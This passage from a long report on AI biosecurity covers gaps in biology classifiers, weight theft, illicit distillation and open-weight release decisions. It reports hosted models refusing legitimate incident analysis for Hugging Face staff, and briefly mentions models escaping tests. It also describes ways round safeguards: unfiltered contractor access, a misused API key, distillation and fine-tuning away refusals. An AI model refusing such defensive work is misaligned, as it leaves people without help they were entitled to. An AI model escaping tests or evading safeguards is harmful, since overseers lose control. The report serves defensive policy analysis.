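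The cheapest improvement is to give fewer people unfiltered access. Carefully screening 50,000 contractors would be slow and expensive, and most of them never need to discuss dangerous biology. If 500 do, the developer can vet them itself and leave the classifier on for everyone else, which makes the vendor's weak screening matter much less.

A similar limit on API keys would have reduced the damage in the second incident. The contractors' key worked for models outside their assignments, including one of the company's most capable. A key limited to one model and one platform is of little use for exploring others. Anthropic's April security work also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to the systems that hold model weights or customer data. This protects against a worse theft than the one that occurred, but does not stop a contractor from misusing a key to query a model.

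### Finding the gaps that remain

Anthropic says its discovery makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz thinks this is the right worry. He says that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had found a route with no classifier rather than a jailbreak.

Anthropic's bug bounty pays participants for getting answers past a running classifier. Developers could pay as much for reports of services where the classifier is missing, since an attacker would find such a service at least as useful as a way past the classifier. The API key case suggests that outsiders sometimes know about such gaps before the company does.

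### No comparable disclosure from other developers

The Next Web reported that, as of August 2026, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI has disclosed that its models escaped from tests, but that failure differs from leaving the filters off for a large group of people.

Other companies have not reported this problem, but that is weak evidence that they have avoided it. Human feedback is a standard part of training, and developers commonly hire the raters through outside vendors. A company that has not looked for such a gap would have nothing to report, and Anthropic found its own only after eleven months.

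Anthropic says it published the failures partly to prompt other developers to check for the same gaps. An employee can easily do this by logging in as a contractor, sending a question that the biology classifier should block, and seeing whether the model answers. Publishing a bad result is harder, because the first company to do so looks worse than competitors that have said nothing.

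## Theft of model weights and copying through distillation

The contractors who obtained an API key in April 2026 could use Anthropic's models only until the company cut them off, but someone who steals a model's weights can keep using the model indefinitely. The developer cannot see what the thief asks or recall the copy, and may never learn of the theft.

Stealing a model is also far cheaper than building one. RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimates that generating about 750 words with an existing model costs less than half a cent. The thief needs powerful computers, which most people would have to rent, and must know the model's architecture (how its calculations fit together). RAND thinks a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

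The developer's safeguards do little to limit someone who steals a model's weights, because the thief can run the model without its blocking classifier and remove its refusals with further training. The thief then has the long, unfiltered access that Anthropic thinks a non-expert would need to make a weapon.

### Keeping the copy or spreading it

A foreign intelligence service that steals a model to catch up in AI has good reason to keep the copy secret. It might share the model with a weapons programme, but such a programme already has experts and laboratories. Criminals are more likely to want money. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes affiliates of the ShinyHunters collective, who steal companies' data and threaten to leak or sell it unless the victim pays. If a similar gang published a model's weights, anyone could download them.

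A lone extremist probably could not steal a model's weights from a leading AI company but could easily download a copy that someone else had stolen. Theft would therefore help attackers with few resources mainly if a more capable thief spread the model.

Weights stolen by a state could also spread further. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, points out that a sophisticated thief might sell the weights, publish them or store them insecurely. It also says that AI companies avoid discussing this. The 2017 WannaCry attack is a precedent from cybersecurity. It infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries using a hacking tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

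### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels based on which attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
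| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, corporate spies and insiders | Approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

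Strong security in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A second copy of the weights on a badly protected machine can make every other precaution useless. SL2 also does not cover insider threats, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The lists of measures for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed proposals, and implementing one would not prove that the weights were safe.

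### The main defences

A developer can start by letting fewer people access the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. The disagreement matters less if most staff use an interface that lets them run the model but not copy its weights.

Limits on the rate of outgoing data slow theft because model weights are so large. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, but would need more than 18 days at a hundredth of that speed, which gives the security team much longer to notice. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits of this kind, which the company hoped to tighten until it became very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. RAND's experts disagreed about the idea,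 with some considering it very useful and cheap and others expecting it to be ineffective and to severely disrupt legitimate work.

Two-person approval makes it harder for someone to steal the weights by using one dishonest employee or one hacked account. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission, which expires automatically. The second person's approval helps only if they consider each request properly.

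Ordinary encryption protects stored weights, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing uses a protected area of the hardware to keep them secret while the model runs. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it as the next step, though it was not ready for routine use. More than 20 leaders and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked it fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

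RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a stricter design that includes data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. RAND says organisations could build such a centre now with proven technology. However, its limited connections and fixed software would suit national security work much better than a public chatbot.

Attackers can also get in through software that the developer did not write. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with an outdated media program on an employee's personal computer. Anthropic allows only approved programs on staff devices, verifies the software packages it uses and buys hardware from vetted suppliers. It also requires partners that host its models to apply equivalent controls.

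### What Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers

The security part of ASL-3, which Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4, requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic said it had added more than 100 security controls and that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks.

| The standard covers | The standard excludes |
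|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups and terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing |
| Corporate espionage teams | "Sophisticated" insiders, and insiders working for a state |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted attacks | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| "Basic" insiders | |

The word "sophisticated" is misleading because it refers to an insider's access, not skill. Anthropic calls insiders sophisticated if they have continuing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. The AI Lab Watch post argues that the standard's exclusion of these insiders probably applies to many employees, and that it also applies to an outsider who hacks one of them. It adds that Anthropic introduced the exclusion just before it had to meet the standard. Two-person approval should still make such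 a theft harder, but the standard does not guarantee protection against it.

Anthropic excluded targeted state attacks because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. That expectation was reasonable for Opus 4 but is harder to defend for Mythos 5, which Anthropic thinks could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The reasoning also leaves out the possibility that someone else might obtain a state's copy.

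According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report says that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can currently protect its model weights from the most capable state attackers. The report describes ten security controls but withholds caveats about six of them, so outsiders cannot tell which ones have weaknesses.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design a novel weapon. Anthropic does not promise to adopt this level of security alone, arguing that careful developers could fall behind while those with the weakest protections set the pace of development. It does promise that its own models with this capability will have protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied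 to a wider range of uses.

### What other developers have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 published company policies, 11 of which cover the security of model weights. The AI Lab Watch post, written a few months earlier, estimates the security level that several companies had actually reached.

OpenAI requires appropriate security controls while it is still developing a model with "High" capability. In 2025 it said it had sufficiently minimised the risk, but not which attackers it could stop. AI Lab Watch guessed that OpenAI's security was slightly above SL2.

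**Google DeepMind** said that it had reached SL2. AI Lab Watch found the claim credible but considered SL2 inadequate for models that might help someone build a biological weapon. The highest level in Google DeepMind's plans was SL4, which it reserved for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost.

Meta includes weight security in its policy and says it will stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if it cannot reduce the risk. These promises are about future models and do not show how well Meta protects the weights it keeps private today.

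xAI claimed that its security would stop a "motivated non-state actor", which would put it near SL3. AI Lab Watch considered this very implausible, because xAI had offered no evidence and even Google did not claim security that strong.

These assessments are more than a year old, so the companies may have improved since. Practice can also fall short of policy. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, which SL2 is supposed to prevent.

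### What has leaked so far

In March 2023, about a week after Meta began offering its LLaMA model to approved researchers, someone posted the weights online. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models. Both leaks came through outsiders who had been given access, so better protection of the developers' servers would not have prevented them.

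Later leaks have received a great deal of attention but did not give anyone a copy of a model.

| Date | What got out | Could outsiders run the model themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | LLaMA's weights | Yes |
| January 2024 | A Mistral model's weights | Yes |
| August 2025 | Hundreds of thousands of conversations with xAI's Grok | No |
| March 2026 | Draft documents about Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model | No |
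| April 2026 | An API key that gave access to Mythos Preview | No, and the access ended when Anthropic closed the route |

The March 2026 documents were in cloud storage that anyone could open, according to vibecodehq's *Anthropic's Reported 'Mythos' Leak Exposed an Unreleased Model*, which relays a report by Fortune. They described the model's abilities and, according to *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026), warned of serious cyber risks. That information could help a thief choose which model to target but would not help anyone make a weapon.

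techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* relays Bloomberg's account of what is probably the April incident. The group guessed where Mythos was online, using details exposed in a breach of Mercor, a company that makes AI training data, and access that one member had through contract work. A leak that seems harmless by itself can therefore help someone reach a model later.

Training methods can also leak. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal a method. Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent such leaks. Leaked methods are far less useful than weights to someone planning an attack, who would still have to train a model, but they could help a rival developer build a dangerous model sooner.

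The public record is probably incomplete. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. National security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a "teacher" model. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for large, covert campaigns to copy another company's model without permission.

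In its September 2026 report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of such campaigns and gave figures for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

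The other two were SenseTime, which bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax, which set up a reseller through a shell company. Anthropic competes with all seven, but says it has high confidence in the attributions. The campaigns were mainly aimed at skills in reasoning, coding and working as an agent. They used Anthropic's generally available models, and the company saw no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

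Limits on individual accounts are a weak defence against operations of this size. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 850 per account. Anthropic therefore looks for links between accounts, blocks suspicious requests and can require users to prove their identity.

A distillation attack could still succeed if the developer missed only a few requests in every thousand. The August risk report counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and clearly improves the student model's performance in a high-risk area such as biology. If Anthropic had blocked 99.9% of Alibaba's exchanges, about 151,000 would still have got through.

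Anthropic also tries to make the answers less useful for training. It shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original, and on Fable 5 a smaller model rewrites some of the text between the steps of a task. The August report describes these defences as "not yet highly robust" against attempts to get round them.

### Does biological ability pass to the copy?

A filter can keep dangerous biology answers out of the data a rival collects for distillation. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes the launch announcement, in which Anthropic said Fable would redirect requests linked to biology or distillation to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. A rival asking Fable about virology would therefore have collected Opus 4.8's answers.

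But the student model has usually already learned a good deal of biology from scientific papers and other text. Training on another model's coding and reasoning can teach it to plan a task, check its work and correct mistakes, and it can then apply those skills to the biology it knows. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation helped a student gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects.

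Anthropic has not published how much distillation improves a student model's biological skill. To test its defences against distillation, the company trained student models on transcripts from its own services. The defences clearly reduced the students' gains in coding and cyber tasks, but the biology results were mixed. The defences may do little to stop biological skill from transferring, or the gains in biology may have been too small or variable to measure well.

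Biology filters probably keep some specialised knowledge out of a student model, especially knowledge missing from the student's own training data. They are much less likely to prevent gains in the student's general reasoning that also make it better at biology. A filtered teacher is therefore safer than an unfiltered one, but its student could still be harmful.

Since the copy lacks the original's safeguards, the new developer has to build its own. If it then publishes the weights, as several of these companies have done with their models, an attacker with few resources can use the copy without stealing anything. A secret copy in a state's data centre might be more capable, but far fewer people could use it.

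### Should security come before capability?

RAND warns that some of the highest-level security measures may take years to put in place, while developers release stronger models every few months. A company that waits to strengthen security until a model is clearly dangerous may have to protect it with measures designed for a weaker model, and it cannot undo a theft.

The incentive to steal model weights may also grow. Anthropic expects tighter customer checks and defences against distillation to make it harder to get unfiltered access in other ways.

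However, a thief gains little from a stolen model if a free one would do the same job, and open-weight models already answer many dangerous biology questions. According to the 2025 AI Lab Watch post, the biological risk would have risen only somewhat if extremists had obtained the models of the time. The laboratory trial described earlier supports this. Novices in the trial used models without safety classifiers, much as a thief would, and gained no significant advantage on the central tasks.

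This objection has weakened as models have improved. Anthropic says Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If that is right, stealing it would add a substantial risk, at least until open-weight models caught up. ai.rud.is calls Zhipu's GLM 5.3 equally capable but doesn't compare the two models on biology. On ABC-Bench, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 trailed Claude Opus 4.6 on two of the three tasks, which suggests there was still a gap earlier in the year.

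Security also gets much more expensive with each level. AI Lab Watch considers SL3 appropriate for 2025 models but argues that even a safety-focused company should not adopt SL5 alone, because less careful competitors would overtake it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort instead. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on US government rules for classified facilities, which suggests how disruptive SL5 would be for an ordinary technology company.

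There is already a strong case for SL3, including protection against insiders with access to the weights, for any model whose developer thinks it needs biology classifiers. Those classifiers do nothing once a criminal group has the weights and publishes them. SL4 is harder to justify for a model that only helps novices with known weapons, but developers should start working on it well before a model can replace expert weapon designers. Anthropic already finds it difficult to say how close its models are to that point.

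## Publishing model weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can obtain them without stealing them. Unlike a victim of theft, the developer chooses when this happens and can test the model first, but it cannot undo the release afterwards.

### What the developer gives up

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, whereas a company that keeps them private can still release them later. Bengio and colleagues explain that hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it or post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot force users of an open model to accept a fix. It can publish a corrected version, but an attacker would keep the old one. By contrast, when Google added a block to Gemini 3.1 Pro's API, the change applied to users whether they wanted it or not.

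The developer also can no longer see how people use the model, so it cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace a harmful use to its source, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and the developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu. Licence terms are a weak substitute for monitoring. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, mention allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade.

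Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than the original training, and it can remove a model's refusals. Tse and colleagues note that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training, so a company that adapts an open model to its own documents might accidentally end up with one that answers dangerous questions. Once somebody posts a version without refusals, other people can use it without knowing how to remove the refusals themselves.

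### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Developers had usually estimated the danger of such a release by counting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who worked at OpenAI, argued in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this method is flawed because it tests the model as released, while a determined attacker would retrain it. They therefore retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible and kept the result private.

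The team assumed an attacker with AI expertise, good infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. They also trained it to browse the web while working on biology problems, and added specialist training material, some of it aimed at the model's weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

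The team compared the retrained model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 that refused fewer requests. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below "High" biological capability, the level at which a model can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. If the retrained gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it should also be below that level.

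| Test | Experts' score | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Mistakes in published protocols | 54% | Below the experts |
| Mistakes in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below the experts |

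The retrained model beat o3 by one point on practical knowledge but scored lower than o3 on the other three tests. It was generally the best of the open models, though usually by a small margin. It was clearly ahead of all three other open models only on the unpublished protocols.

SecureBio's tests were slightly less reassuring. On average across four of them, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that SecureBio's wider assessment, which included manual red-teaming, still found the model less reliable and less thorough than o3.

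Later accounts of the paper by Wallace and colleagues do not always match it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 points below o3 on practical knowledge, while the paper puts the retrained model one point above o3. The difference may arise because the paper tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the model card, which also ranks o3 first on that test, used the released version. Either gap is too small to matter, given error margins of several points on some tests. Zhang's summary of the paper's conclusion is more misleading, because Zhang writes that the release could add new biological capabilities but omits the finding that it would not significantly advance what was already possible.

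OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing gpt-oss-120b. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High capability even after retraining, and at least one existing open model came close to the retrained version on most tests. Outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) had made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

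Retraining a model before publishing it is a much better test than counting refusals, and the decision to publish was reasonable on this evidence. But the safety margin was small. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as having High biological capability. Wallace and colleagues admit that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. Attackers can also keep trying for years, with better tools than existed in 2025.

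### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

OpenAI's comparison with other open models was an estimate of marginal risk, which is how much greater the danger would be if a developer published a model than if it did not, over the same period. The difference is small if people can already download an equally capable model or if a rival is about to publish one. If the rival would publish in four months, the release mainly gives attackers a four-month head start.

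This is a fair way to judge a single release. Without it, a developer could be blamed for help that an attacker could have got from a search engine or an older model, and might withhold a useful model without making anyone safer.

One problem with judging a new model's risk against existing open models is that the baseline changes as other companies release models. When OpenAI began testing gpt-oss, it mainly compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the retrained version of gpt-oss generally beat in SecureBio's assessment. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the testing, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. Their scores supported its conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance open models' biological abilities. These releases made gpt-oss look safer, although its own abilities had not changed.

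Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% compared with the best one before it. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, but after ten releases the attacker's chance is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. Wallace and colleagues warn about this cumulative effect, as do Bengio and colleagues.

A developer can guard against it by also setting an absolute limit, a level of ability above which it will not publish a model's weights, whatever its competitors have done. Tse and colleagues argue that such limits should be stricter for open models than for hosted ones, because a host can rely on filters and monitoring if the tests miss something. But once several open models exceed the limit, a company that withholds a similar model gives up the benefits of publishing and protects very little. The limit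 therefore works best if most leading developers adopt it before any of them crosses it.

### Open models since gpt-oss

Open-weight models have improved quickly since August 2025, and most estimates put them less than a year behind the best closed ones.

| Who measured | When | What they measured | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research group | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
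| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | April 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

The Epoch AI figure appears in the references of *BioTIER* (2026), and the US figure comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The British figure comes from Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which also reports that the same institute measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025.

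These figures provide little information about biology in particular. CAISI included a science benchmark that mixes biology with physics and chemistry. AISI measured the lag on hacking tasks, and CAISI also focused on hacking when it found that Kimi K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2, previously the leading open model.

The best independent evidence on biology comes from ABC-Bench, where the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 beat the experts' average on all three tasks, although the same doubts about the human scores apply. Open models are also easier to get answers from, since none of those in SecureBio's refusal benchmark refused even half of the prompts it should have.

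Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic put under its ASL-3 protections, came out in May 2025. If open models were eight months behind, they would have reached a similar level of general capability around January 2026. Their biology capabilities might have lagged further, and Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 was dangerous. Even so, OpenAI's finding that the open models of 2025 were below its threshold no longer gives much reassurance about the best open models available now.

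Access is still uneven, because the largest models are hard to run. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. OpenAI says that gpt-oss-120b fits on a single high-end chip and that gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. A lone attacker could run gpt-oss-20b at home, but would probably have to rent data centre equipment to run Kimi K3 or pay a company that hosts it.

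### What open weights are good for

Researchers who study how a model works internally often need its weights, because an API shows them only the answers. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about an open model and retrain it to see how well its safeguards hold.

Open weights matter even more to institutions that cannot afford a hosted model or are not allowed to send their data to one. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so patients' records stay on site. A university can adapt one to a language that commercial developers neglect. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 on HealthBench, a test based on realistic health conversations, and argued that open models could be especially useful in global health. Open models are also available to the independent researchers and small clinics that vetted-access programmes tend to leave out.

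Defenders sometimes need a model that no company can switch off or filter. Commey describes a July 2026 incident in which an AI agent broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. The company's staff asked hosted models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open model running on their own machines. Doctors and virologists could face the same problem in an outbreak if a hosted model refused to discuss the pathogen.

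Finally, open weights leave less power with a few companies and governments. Anthropic's customers lost access to Mythos 5 when US export controls required it, but nobody can withdraw a model that a laboratory has already downloaded. Laboratories can therefore depend on open models, although the same permanence makes releasing them dangerous.

### Why a developer might still withhold

The strongest reason for caution is that a developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, but can still publish them after waiting six months. People may discover dangerous uses of a model long after its release, and the developer could then do little except warn governments. Bengio and colleagues point out that open models can also help attackers study the weaknesses of similar closed models without the closed models' developers noticing.

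Many of the benefits of publishing weights do not depend on a model's most dangerous abilities. A clinic that summarises patients' notes, for example, does not need a model that can outperform virologists. Most open models are far below that level, which is why Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models close to the frontier. The argument is about a small number of releases. The people who would lose most if those models were withheld include researchers working on vaccines and outbreaks.

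### A model of who withholding delays

Commey tries to combine these considerations in one calculation. It rests on the observation that withholding a model delays only people who cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. A state or a well-funded criminal group might steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers or use a foreign model, while a small team of defenders often has none of these options.

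The calculation covers sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders. If the developer withholds the model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find a substitute after a random wait. Commey assumes that the chance of finding one stays constant over time, so each of these two groups has a single rate, λ, and an average wait of 1/λ years. The baseline rates are 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

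After t years, the chance that a group still has no substitute is e^(−λt), where λ is the yearly rate at which the group finds one. Publication helps a group only if it has no substitute, so this chance is also the share of the model's usefulness that publication adds. After one year, that share is about 39% for the sophisticated attackers and 50% for the defenders. If both groups find the model equally useful, the defenders gain more. Opportunistic attackers rarely find a substitute by themselves, so publication gives them almost the full benefit.

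Commey then scores each of four policies by adding the benefits of access, the harm from opportunistic misuse, the losses from delay and a one-time penalty for a release that nobody can withdraw.

| Policy | Baseline score (higher is better) | Share of 2,048 scenarios in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then publication | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
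| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate publication with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Safeguards on an open model improve its score even though sophisticated attackers can remove them, because they still put off some opportunistic users.

Commey chose the inputs to illustrate how the argument works, so the shares are not probabilities. The ranking depends heavily on those inputs. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of scenarios when the inputs varied over a narrow range and in 32.3% when they varied over a wide one. Its share was 2.5% in the quarter of scenarios with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most.

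The examples are mostly about cybersecurity, and two features of biology would shift the ranking towards withholding. The first is how bad the worst outcome could be. Commey's baseline gives immediate publication with safeguards a one-time cost of 0.38. Raising that to about 0.73, with nothing else changed, would make controlled access better than immediate publication with safeguards. Accounting for even a small chance of a severe pandemic could raise it far higher.

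The case for giving defenders a model early also depends on what they plan to build, because some biological defences may take years to put in place. In the baseline, selected defenders need about five months on average, and the best plan gives them the model 1.72 years before everyone else. Under Commey's formula, they then have about a 72% chance of being ready before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before publication. If protection took four years on average, as a new vaccine might, that chance would fall to about 18%. Software for detecting outbreaks could be ready much sooner.

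The calculation is most useful as a list of questions to answer before a release. A developer that wants to withhold a model should be able to say which attackers withholding it would delay and for how long, while one that wants to publish should be able to say which defenders would benefit and how soon they could use the model.

### Anthropic's position

In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic said it had never advocated banning open weights. It called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". It argued that a ban on use by American businesses would do nothing to stop biological attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

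Anthropic instead wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities. The tests would cover biology, hacking and whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The company says they would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree because it too would suffer from a biological attack.

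Anthropic disagrees with the claim, in an open letter from technology companies, that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. It worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if everything went well. The same difference in speed weakens the case for publication in Commey's calculation.

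Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would benefit from rules that held back open competitors. But its proposal is fairer than a ban because it applies to the company's own models and allows the release of harmless open models. A strict biology test could still amount to a ban on publishing the most capable models. If a hosted model fails, its developer can add filters or vet users, but the developer of an open model has few such options.

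### Between open and closed

Developers can also choose an option between publishing a model's weights and withholding them. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model in tiers, widening access as the evidence of its safety improves.

A developer could give the weights only to approved researchers, who could then study the model closely without the weights becoming public. But each recipient must guard its copy as well as the developer would, and not every recipient of LLaMA did. Letting researchers fine-tune and examine the model on the developer's own servers is safer, although it costs the developer more and gives the researchers less freedom.

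Delaying publication gives the developer time to watch how people use a hosted version and to fix problems. OpenAI took about nine months to publish the largest version of GPT-2. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model, which is too little time to learn much from users, let alone to prepare a biological defence.

A developer can also make the weights themselves less dangerous by removing hazardous biology from the training data. The model then never learns this material, and an attacker has to teach it to the model from scratch. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model.

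In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering hazardous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). A list of keywords flagged documents that might contain hazardous biology. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training documents. The milder version used a classifier to check some of the flagged documents and kept those the classifier judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

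The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on questions about hazardous biology and about as well on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text. The filtered models remained resistant to this training, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far.

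There are several reasons to be careful with this result. The models were small and were tested on multiple-choice or similar factual questions, which are very different from planning an experiment. The team's attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, far less effort than the budget of millions of dollars that Wallace and colleagues imagined would allow. A filtered model can also use hazardous information it is given, for example through a web search. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the information that way needs the model less. But the model might still explain the material or help apply it, and those are the steps where a novice needs the most help.

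Mild filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but was trained without these cuts to biology data, and found no clear difference on biology tests. Strict filtering probably reduces a model's usefulness more than tests on unrelated subjects show, since a model that knows little virology is also less useful for developing a vaccine.

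Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering by suppressing medical knowledge while a model was training. Restoring that knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. Their model had only 1 billion parameters, and they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues tried a related idea, teaching a model false biology, but it gave no convincing improvement over filtering.

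Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute how durable filtering is. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they report that the advantage of the *Deep Ignorance* models can disappear under a different kind of test. Filtering is still worth doing, because it is cheap and should hinder people with little expertise. But developers cannot assume that a filtered model is safe to publish. They should retrain it as a well-funded attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and base their decision on what the retrained version can do.

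## Specialised biological AI tools and their training data

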